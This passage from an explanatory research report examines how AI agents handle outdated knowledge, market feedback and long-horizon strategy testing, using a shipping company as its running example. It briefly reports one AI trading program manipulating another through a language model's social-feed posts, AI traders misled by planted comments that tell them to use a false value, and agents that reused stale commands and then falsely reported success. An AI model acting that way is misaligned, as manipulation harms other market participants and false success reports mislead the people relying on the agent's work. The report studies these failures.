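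The signals might instead have weakened because trading became cheaper for everyone. McLean and Pontiff compared signals within the same month to remove such general trends, and still found a decline of 53 per cent after publication. But Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on the role of publication. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for signals that had worked in the same periods as about 200 published ones. After those periods, the signals they found kept 51 per cent of their returns, and the published signals kept 53 per cent. Allowing for a general drop in returns after 2004 removed nearly all of the decline in most published signals.

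The search often found signals with the same themes as the published studies, so publication may have weakened those signals too. The decay is well established, but researchers still dispute how much of it publication caused. The practical lesson for investors is much the same whatever the cause, since competitors can find a profitable pattern in a journal or by searching the data themselves.

### An opponent who knows the window

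Traders can weaken a signal without knowing who else uses it, but an opponent who knows exactly how a learner uses its past can do more damage. Suppose the shipping company gives credit to any customer who hasn't missed a payment in the past 12 months. A dishonest customer can pay small bills for a year and then default on a large one. A year later the default is outside the window, and the customer can do it again. A five-year window would limit the trick to once every five years, but an honest customer who missed one payment would also have to wait that long for credit.

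*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the theory of learning against opponents who respond to the learner's decisions. Suppose the company has one spare ship and sends it each week to whichever of two routes has earned more so far. A rival can predict the choice and flood that route with its own ships, so that the route earns nothing while the other earns 1. The company then earns nothing, although staying on either route would have earned 1 in about half the weeks. Any rule without randomness can fail this badly, however long its window, because the rival can work out the next choice.

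If the company tosses a coin each week, the rival can flood the right route only half the time. A method called exponential weights combines randomness with learning. It chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $(1+\eta)^{U_a}$, where $U_a$ is the action's total past payoff, measured in units of the largest payoff possible in one round, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Hartline compares the result with the best single action in hindsight. The average shortfall per round is known as regret. With $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and a suitable $\eta$, expected regret is at most

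$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

For two routes, the limit is 17 per cent of the largest payoff after 100 rounds and 1.7 per cent after 10,000. After four rounds it is 83 per cent, so the guarantee is almost useless to a board with only four slumps to learn from.

A learner with low regret can still be manipulated. An opponent can let one action build up a good record and then make it perform badly, while the learner keeps choosing it because of its past success. A stricter standard, no swap regret, requires that across all the rounds in which the learner chose a given action, no other action would have done noticeably better. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent facing a learner that meets this standard can gain essentially no more than by committing openly to one strategy and letting the learner respond as well as it can. If the learner has only two actions,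 ordinary low regret is enough. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that against any learner that doesn't meet the stricter standard, there is some game in which an opponent can gain much more.

Regret compares the learner's choices with what another action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. As in the Lucas critique, this limits the guarantees, because the opponent might have moved differently if the learner had. Randomizing can also lower the learner's payoff when nobody is responding, so the company has reason to be unpredictable when it faces a rival but not when it plans for the weather. Hartline notes that choosing the past winner is optimal if payoffs are independent draws from fixed probabilities.

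AI traders can learn this kind of exploitation too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports a simulation in which one trading program controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate another trader that relied on the mood of the feed, and increased its own profit by about 50 per cent.

### When many agents use the same model

Many agents can together change a market without intending to, and records from before they arrived don't show this effect. If ten shipping lines use the same AI model and the same records, all ten may conclude that a route needs one more ship. The old freight rates were a good guide for one line acting alone, but ten new ships could make the route unprofitable.

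Suppose a one-unit change in one company's forecast moves the freight rate by only 0.05. A company that tests its model alone will find almost no effect. If ten companies publish the same forecast, the combined effect is 0.5, and retraining settles at 20 as before. With thirty companies, the combined effect is 1.5 and retraining never settles, although no company has changed its model.

Similar agents also make similar mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, consider the part of each trader's action that doesn't push the price towards an asset's true value. If this part has variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between traders, its average over $N$ traders has variance

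$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which would fall only to about 0.010 with an unlimited number of such models. Pairs of more capable models acted more alike, but whether the two came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons.

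They then simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each simulation, the AI traders all ran on the same model and any others traded at random. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. In another version, every AI trader also received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

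The comments contained instructions to use the lower value, so the test partly measured how readily the traders followed bad advice. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also less capable than today's best models. Still, the simulations show that agreement between agents can improve prices or distort them, depending on whether their shared information is right. Good performance with accurate news is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when the same false story reaches all of them.

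Other experiments suggest that AI agents don't always follow one another. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, language models in Federal Reserve experiments herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. But agents can act alike without copying each other if they interpret the same news the same way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded coordination between AI agents at different firms in a live market.

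Real share prices provide some indirect evidence. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested a strategy that bought or sold American shares according to how OpenAI's models rated news headlines. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that growing use of AI made prices reflect news faster. But ChatGPT became public only at the end of November 2022, so its use can't account for most of the first and largest fall.

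The shipping company can still use records from before its rivals adopted AI to estimate how much fuel a ship burns or how cargo varies with the seasons. Those records are a much weaker guide to how rivals will respond to a new route. To predict their response, the company needs recent data and some idea of how many rivals will get the same advice.

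## How well do AI agents notice that what they know is out of date?

The shipping company's pricing agent may have recent data about rivals and still use them badly. It can rely on a memory that is out of date, or it can overreact to the latest report. Researchers have tested AI agents for both errors, mostly in 2026, though often with models that are small or no longer among the best.

### Changes that a user only implies

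A stale memory is hard to spot when nothing contradicts it directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented conversation histories between a user and an assistant. In one example, the user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. They never say they have stopped cycling, so the assistant has to infer this before it suggests a way to get to work.

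Each history contains up to 150,000 tokens, most of them unrelated conversation. Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each, 1,200 in all:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
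- A practical request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for this week's commuting plan.

In half of the histories, the old and new statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as in the example of the broken leg and cycling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine language models tested and for CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built around GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model.

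| Model | Same thing: direct | False premise | Practical | Linked things: direct | False premise | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

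Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models. It recognized 92 per cent of the simpler changes when asked about them directly, but when a user wrongly assumed that the old facts were still true, it rejected the false premise only 30 per cent of the time.

Some of the failures are debatable. In one scenario, a user who was used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. STALE treats this as proof that the user has moved, but they could be on holiday, and a careful assistant might ask which it is. However, human experts reviewed the scenarios, and the AI judge that marked the answers agreed with human markers 95.8 per cent of the time.

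The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published STALE scores for today's strongest models. In September, *TRACE* (2026) used a Qwen model to test memory systems on the 200 histories with linked changes. On one measure, its own system scored 39 per cent and the best rival method 18 per cent. Those scores compare memory systems, so they don't show whether newer frontier models have improved.

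### Finding the new fact but using the old one

An agent can find the new fact and still give the old answer. Chao and colleagues examined this in LightMem, a system that stores notes for a language model. For direct questions, its search found the new fact 77.5 per cent of the time, but 56 per cent of the answers in those cases were wrong. When the question contained a false premise, 99 per cent were wrong.

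When LightMem stored the new fact, it found the related old note about 60 per cent of the time, but classified only 3.3 per cent of those notes as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in storage, and the search ranked the old one first for 88 per cent of direct questions.

CUPMem instead processes old notes as soon as new information arrives, keeping them, replacing them, or marking them as outdated or uncertain. It also searches for notes on related subjects. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, with the largest gains on false premises and direct questions. GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still did worse on practical requests than Gemini did without any memory system.

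Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much a single outdated statement reduces a model's accuracy. They gave two Qwen models a question and four numbered statements, and told the models that higher numbers were newer. At first, one statement gave the current fact and the other three were unrelated. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an old version of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74 correct answers out of 74 to 33, and the newer, larger Qwen3-14B fell from 74 to 65, with both models giving the old value every time they were wrong.

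When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens to 512, Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 per cent, even though the search had found the current fact every time.

The effect may not come from age alone, because the updates in this test often contradict common knowledge. For example, one old statement correctly names Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but the "update" names Thomas Kyd. The models may have followed what they learned in training. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) also found that the trend in reliance on stale evidence reverses as models grow, so results from small models may not apply to large ones.

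Ordinary search, which looks for similar text, does little to help agents avoid outdated facts. According to *StaleBench* (2026), it returned the outdated version of a real fact 53 per cent of the time, close to chance, because both versions mention the person or thing in the question.

Some agents follow old notes even when they have current information. In *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), models had to cross a grid of ice with deadly holes. They always received a current description of the whole grid, and in some runs they also received notes on every square, made before about 14 per cent of the squares changed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, died in 74.4 per cent of runs with the old notes and in 28.0 per cent without any. When it first compared the notes with the grid and removed those that conflicted, deaths fell to 31.6 per cent, which was still no better than having no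 notes.

### Changes that nobody announces

In all of these tests, the agent receives the new information in some form. But a port could change its bank details without telling the shipping company's agent. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) studied such unannounced changes, which they call silent drift, although each change is sudden. They built 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes.

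An agent attempts each task six times. After the third attempt, the researchers change the facts that determine the right answer. For example, they might reassign a friend's phone number to a stranger, so that an agent relying on its memory of whom to pay will pay the wrong person. They also run a control version in which nothing changes, to separate the harm done by the change from the difficulty of the task. The table shows results for the last three attempts at the 700 main tasks. The last column covers 849 attempts at tasks that required an action, such as a payment.

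| Agent | Success, no change | Success after a change | Actions on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves each task afresh | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |
| Trusts its memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 |
| Checks its memory first | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |

The trusting agent hardly recovered on later attempts because it had no sign that it was wrong. On the question-answering tasks, it had found the right answer before the change in 1,260 cases, and it gave the same answer afterwards in all of them.

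These figures make memory look worse than it would usually be, because Ren and Zhang changed the relevant fact in every task. Trusting memory would succeed more often than solving afresh if fewer than about 18 per cent of tasks had changed, and more often than checking if fewer than about 5 per cent had. But success rates don't reflect that paying a stranger is worse than leaving a task unfinished.

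The agent that checks its notes stores each answer with the facts it depends on, and looks those facts up again before reusing the answer. Before repeating a payment, for example, it confirms that the phone number still belongs to the same contact. The lookups take little compute because they don't use the language model. On the first attempt after a change, they caught all 537 outdated notes they examined. When only unrelated data changed, 3,271 checks produced no false alarms.

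A check can still miss a change in something it doesn't cover. For example, to remember which song was played most, the agent stored the play counts of the top three. In 18 tests, an item from further down a ranking jumped to first place, and the check missed it every time. Checking the whole list caught all 18 changes but took three times as many lookups.

Ren and Zhang also wrote the checks for the main tasks themselves. On 87 unfamiliar tasks, where the agent had to write its own checks, it succeeded 55.9 per cent of the time after a change. Solving each task from scratch worked 55.2 per cent of the time, so the agent's main advantage was a 23 per cent lower cost per success. All the agents ran on Qwen models, and real apps may be less orderly than simulated ones.

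### When to trust, check or start again

Checking isn't always worth the cost. Let $q$ be the chance that a memory is still right, and $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong one. If the check is reliable, the expected costs are:

$$\text{trust: } C_{\text{reuse}}+(1-q)L$$

$$\text{check: } C_{\text{check}}+q\,C_{\text{reuse}}+(1-q)\,C_{\text{solve}}$$

$$\text{start again: } C_{\text{solve}}$$

Ren and Zhang's rule for preferring a check to a fresh start follows from the last two lines:

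$$C_{\text{check}}<q\,(C_{\text{solve}}-C_{\text{reuse}})$$

Suppose the shipping company's agent remembers a supplier's account number. Reusing the number costs $1, checking it costs $2 and finding it from scratch costs $10.

| Chance the number is still right | Loss from a wrong payment | Trust | Check | Start again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $500 | $26.00 | **$3.45** | $10.00 |
| 95% | $20 | **$2.00** | $3.45 | $10.00 |
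| 10% | $500 | $451.00 | $11.10 | **$10.00** |

Checking an answer that depends on many facts can take as much work as producing it again. This happened in Ren and Zhang's simulations when the answer combined a large number of items. It could also happen with a plan for a new shipping route.

The agent could instead give every note an expiry date, but notes would then expire on schedule whether or not anything had changed. Ren and Zhang compared expiry dates with checking notes over sequences of ten attempts, with changes at irregular times. After a change, an agent that checked its notes succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one using the best expiry rule. A short lifetime made the agent redo work unnecessarily, while a long one left more outdated notes in use.

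### Habits that stop an agent from learning

Agents store procedures as well as facts, and experience can make a changed procedure harder to notice. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed software tools without notice. Agents that had used the earlier versions failed on most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied their old commands even when the tool's current description showed the change, and then reported success. Telling them about the update barely helped.

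Wiping the agents' memory would not be a good general solution. Xu and colleagues found that experience allowed agents to succeed when a tool's documentation was incomplete. The harm from outdated knowledge also depends on the kind of change. In *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), agents using learned website skills succeeded on 41.0 per cent of tasks, but this fell to 35.2 per cent when the site looked different and to 18.7 per cent when the change affected how the steps could be carried out.

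*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) treats a memory as a hypothesis about what an action will do. The system compares each result with the stored results of the same action in the same situation. If a new result is very unlikely given the stored ones, and such surprises persist, the agent repeats the action several times and replaces the old records with the new results.

In a simulated online shop, GPT-4o with an ordinary memory succeeded in 85 per cent of 20 rounds, but in none after either of two changes to the shop. With GLOVE, it succeeded in 85 per cent of rounds after the first change and 95 per cent after the second.

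GLOVE also showed a problem with learning from only the latest results. On an icy grid like Sun and Zhang's, the first change made it deadly to move down from a certain square, and the second made it safe again. Yin and Du tried six simpler rules, including a sliding window, discounting by age and a reset whenever a detector signaled a change. Five never succeeded in the 20 rounds after the second change. An agent that kept only the latest result for each move never moved down in 381 moves, so it never discovered that moving down was safe again. Regularly wiping old memories led to 7 successes, and GLOVE led to 15.

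A shorter window doesn't solve this, because no new records arrive to replace the old one. The shipping company could have the same problem. If it leaves a route after a bad year, it stops collecting bookings there, and decisions based on its last records will still be to stay away.

Retesting is much easier for tactics than for strategy. If an action always has the same result, one repeat is enough. When results vary, Yin and Du guarantee an accurate estimate after

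$$m\ge\frac{2\,(K\ln 2+\ln(1/p))}{\varepsilon^2}$$

repeats, where $K$ is the number of possible outcomes, $p$ is the tolerated chance of failure and $\varepsilon$ is the error summed over all the outcomes' probabilities. For two outcomes, it takes about 220 repeats to estimate each probability to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The company can offer a price 220 times, but it can't launch a route 220 times.

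For actions that an agent can't safely repeat, GLOVE sets the suspect memory aside and waits for evidence from normal use. In one test, this meant the agent recovered from the first change at episode 32 instead of episode 26, and from the second at episode 54 instead of episode 45.

### Overreacting to the latest news

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tests whether giving models current news makes up for their outdated knowledge. Four models answered 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, covering January to July 2025. They answered first from their training alone, and then with up to ten extracts from news published before each question was created. The table shows accuracy averaged across the four models.

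| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All questions | 64% | 62% |

Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning to see how news could turn a right answer into a wrong one. One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model correctly answered no, because the index was near a level it had struggled to pass and few trading days remained. When given news of "record highs" and optimistic analysts, the model answered yes. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, since the latest headlines outweighed the longer history.

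Rumours had a similar effect. A model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150 per cent by the end of June, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. It changed its answer after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely. News could even cause a model to misinterpret a question, as when it took one about applications to MATS, an academic programme, to be about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

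These examples show how the errors happen, but not how often. The S&P question concerned finance, the subject in which news helped most. Each subject had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a model's score in that subject by four points. News also raised the overall score of OpenAI's GPT-5, the newest of the four models, from 63 to 66 per cent, while the other three lost two to four points.

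A reminder of base rates might make a model less easily swayed. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which concerns forecasts that get worse with more news, includes a prompt that reminds the model that most such questions end in "no" and that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen.

Models can overreact to plain numbers too. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the last 40 values of a series and had it forecast the next two. The model put too much weight on the latest value, especially when deviations from the average faded quickly. Suppose a freight rate averages $2,000 and only a fifth of any deviation lasts into the next week. After a week at $2,100, the best forecast is $2,020, but a forecaster who expects half the deviation to last would forecast $2,050.

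This weakness may mainly affect smaller models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that advanced large models, when forecasting one step ahead, judged quite accurately how long deviations last. Smaller models overestimated how long they last, as people do.

### The lifetime of context

Models may use outdated facts and overreact to news for the same reason: they may rely on the text closest to the question without checking whether it still applies or how reliable it is. An assistant asked for a bicycle maintenance plan follows the old fact in the request, and a forecaster given ten articles about tariffs follows the articles. If so, telling the model to always prefer the newest statement would help with the user who moved to Portland but make the forecaster even more vulnerable to rumours.

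*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents whose weights stay fixed and that adapt only through their context, such as records of earlier actions and their results. More context usually means more evidence while conditions are stable, but Run and Ding write that "context has a lifetime" when conditions change. It helps while it describes current conditions, does harm once it ties the agent to past ones, and can become useful again if those past conditions return.

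Run and Ding describe several ways in which an agent can misjudge that lifetime. Suppose the company's pricing agent learned during a boom that customers would pay a surcharge in the last week before sailing. In stale imitation, the agent copies those profitable quotes during a slump. In context inertia, it notices that customers are refusing the surcharge but changes its prices late, because thousands of records from the boom outweigh the new ones. In over-forgetting, it deletes the boom records and has to learn about surcharges again in the next boom.

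No simple rule for choosing records avoids all of these errors. A search for similar situations can return quotes from the wrong regime, and a search for profitable ones will favour the boom. A preference for recent records fails when the boom returns. Run and Ding therefore want each memory method tested on one case where the agent should discard old context and another where it should recover it. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) partly does this by measuring whether an agent records a changed rule and whether it keeps experience that is still valid.

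Run and Ding consider written summaries especially risky. A summary turns many observations into advice, which can still sound authoritative after conditions have made it wrong. For example, the note "Customers accept a 10 per cent surcharge in the final week" doesn't show that it rests on forty quotes from a boom three years ago. If it included the dates, the number of quotes and the state of the market, the agent would have some way to judge whether it still applied. The warning is based on reasoning about how summaries work, without a measurement of how much more harm they do than the original records.

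### Few tests of strategic lessons

Strategic lessons usually take the form of summaries. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory systems that keep raw records, those that correct them, and those that draw general strategies from many records. They note that a once-sound strategy can gradually lose its value, and that outdated knowledge often fails without obvious signs.

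Yet nearly all existing tests concern facts and tools, such as an address, a phone number, a web page or a safe square on a grid. Each has a current right answer that the agent can infer, look up or discover by trying. Few tests measure whether an agent can tell if a strategic lesson still holds, such as that it is better to enter a route before rivals do. The agent can't look up the answer in a database, and the result of acting on the lesson may take years to appear. Good scores on facts and tools are therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice when a strategy had stopped working.

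*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) comes closest. It changes command-line tasks so that an assumption behind an agent's successful approach no longer holds, but the goal can still be reached another way. It then tests whether the agent revises its approach. These "strategies" would be closer to tactics for the shipping company, because each is a way of completing one task, and the evidence against it appears while the agent is still working.

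In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), agents use results to learn when a stored skill is still worth using. They update only the evidence about when the skill helps, not the skill itself. This way of learning suits skills that an agent uses often, but not decisions that a company makes once a year, such as opening a route. The paper also reports that a real software agent's history contained checks that had once been relevant but no longer applied.

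## How can an agent be tested before it is trusted with decisions that last for years?

An agent that does well on tests of facts and tools may still give poor strategic advice, so the shipping company needs to test the advice itself. Letting the agent advise on routes and ships and counting how often it is right would take decades.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose the agent makes five recommendations a year about opening or closing routes, and each turns out well or badly. An agent that merely guesses is right half the time. To tell an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time from a guesser, the company needs about

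$$n=\left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx150$$

independent outcomes. The 1.64 limits a guesser's chance of passing to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the better agent an 80 per cent chance of passing.

| True success rate | Outcomes needed | Years at five decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 120 |
| 60% | 150 | 30 |
| 70% | 37 | 7 |
| 80% | 15 | 3 |

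Even these figures are optimistic, because five route decisions made in the same year depend on the same market. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.3, the five outcomes give only as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and the test takes 66 years instead of 30, by which time the model's maker will have long since retired it.

### When the agent already knows what happened

A historical test, which uses a past decision, avoids waiting years for the outcome. The company could give the agent its records up to 2007, ask whether to order ships, and compare the advice with what happened next. But if the agent's model was trained on text up to 2026, its training data includes accounts of the 2008 financial crisis. This flaw, in which the system already has information about later events, is called look-ahead leakage.

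*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that the choice of test questions can reveal the answers even when later records are hidden. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. A forecaster could answer at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one earlier test set this way, and at least 10 per cent in another. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the date of the test.

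Search tools can also leak later information, even with a date limit. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Prize, which the committee announced in October. Company accounts can contain later information too. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer report the figures investors originally saw.

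Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and gave them 477 questions from a forecasting competition. Without the instruction, the models did much better on events that happened before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48 per cent of that advantage overall, with 91 per cent removed for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Knowledge of famous events may be harder to suppress because the training text covers them so heavily, and a board would naturally choose famous crises for a test of policy.

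To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li, Wang and colleagues compared two models on questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training ended earlier, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the leak, because about 98 per cent of it contained no reference to later events.

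### Models that stop at a past date

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before a cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve small models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text collected by its cutoff. The researchers then taught the models to follow instructions, using questions and answers composed almost entirely of words from documents of the same period to keep out later knowledge.

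Yan and colleagues then had the models judge whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. Trading on these judgements gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when each year's headlines went to a model whose training data ended before that year began. The ratio rose to 3.65 when the 2024 model judged all the headlines. They attribute the difference to look-ahead leakage, though the 2024 model was also slightly better at general language tasks than the 2013 one, which could explain a small part of it.

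The ChronoGPT-Instruct models, described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), include one whose training data ends in 1999. It can be tested on more than two decades of events it has not seen, including the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. But these models are weak. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and performs nearly as well as ordinary open models of similar size, which are far less capable than the agent the company would use. Such models are therefore better for testing a method, such as a rule for discarding old notes, than for testing a particular agent.

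Training a language model on very old text can also cause errors, because words change meaning. *NoLBERT* (2025) calls this lookback bias and gives the example of "running a program", which meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. To keep meanings consistent, its developers trained the model only on text from 1976 to 1995. Forecasters make a similar choice when they decide which years of price data to use.

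### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

In a live forecasting test, forecasters predict events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers cannot leak. AI systems now do about as well on these tests as the best human forecasters. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals regularly compete against a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's score against the professionals, where zero means that both did equally well.

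| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led the separate Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026.

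ForecastBench, another live test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on an old human score. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

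Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market's current estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August and, after allowing for their number, found that none reliably beat the market estimate, including the superforecasters. A good score on these questions may therefore show only that a system copies the market when it should.

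The main limitation for the shipping company is that ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after submission, while a ship sails for twenty years. Short-range skill seems to last longer on some subjects than on others. The experts in Tetlock's study kept nearly all their accuracy over 25 years on nuclear weapons but lost more of it on borders. Fast-changing subjects are especially risky. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and that AI then solved one. A single surprise proves little, but Alexander says that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

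Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if the board opens a route. AI systems did significantly worse on these questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Companies that borrow heavily may earn more the following year because they tend to borrow in good markets, even if borrowing itself doesn't raise profits. Alexander reports that the institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to measure the decision's real effect.

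The company can run its own live test by asking for the forecasts behind each recommendation. When the agent proposes a route, it could also make ten predictions that can be checked within a year, such as the number of bookings or whether a rival will enter. Five recommendations a year would produce 50 outcomes. If the ten outcomes for each route have a correlation of 0.1, those 50 provide about as much information as 26 independent ones, so the company would have the equivalent of its 150 in less than six years. This tests the reasons for a plan, though the plan can still fail later for another reason.

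### A war that began after training

A war in the Middle East that began in late February 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to test strategic reasoning without leakage. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models whose training had ended before the war. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each, they gave the models the news published up to then and asked for the probability of various developments, 42 in all.

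The score was one minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so a model that always answered 50 per cent would get 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects, such as gas prices after Qatar stopped production, where they scored 0.79. They averaged 0.67 on political signals and whether the war would spread.

The models also had to weigh a recent precedent from the news reports, a twelve-day war in June 2025 that had stayed limited. Several judged it a poor guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that Iran's leaders feared total war less because they had already survived one American attack. Neustadt and May wanted decision-makers to list relevant differences of this kind. The models were less sure about how long the fighting would last. Claude's first estimate for a ceasefire framework was two to eight weeks, and by 6 March it had risen to six to twelve weeks.

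Li, Li and Zhou warn against treating the study as a benchmark. All 42 questions concern one war, so they are much less informative than 42 independent outcomes. The researchers also scored most developments within weeks. Newer tests such as *FutureSim* (2026) and *ForecastGym* (2026) replay real events, which makes it easier to compare agents under the same conditions.

### Twenty years of markets

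Short tests can also make an agent look good because they cover only one regime. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found that researchers had often tested AI trading agents for less than a year on fewer than ten shares. One agent, FinMem, had a published return of 62 per cent on Tesla shares over six months from October 2022. When Li, Kim and colleagues reran it for the same months, it earned 20 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 5 per cent with the larger GPT-4o. On Microsoft shares, the two versions lost 7 per cent and gained 13 per cent, while holding the shares gained 21 per cent.

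The researchers then built a longer test called FINSABER, with two decades of data and more than 100 shares, including those of companies that had since left the stock exchange. Leaving out failed companies would have made every strategy look safer than it was. Over the longer period, the agents largely lost their advantage. They were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when markets fell.

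Leakage is unlikely to explain these poor results, because the models' training covered most of the test period and knowing the outcomes should normally have helped. Today's models might trade much better than these older ones, but this is hard to test. A model trained on text up to mid-2026 has only a few months of unseen market history, which may contain a single market regime.

### Planting a change

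Researchers can create as many changes as they need in a simulation. In a planted-change test, they alter the rules at a moment the agent doesn't know and measure how it copes. Recovery time is the number of decisions before its results return to within a chosen margin of those of a planner who knows about the change. The loss after the shift adds up the shortfall:

$$L=\sum_{t=c}^{c+T}(u_t^*-u_t)$$

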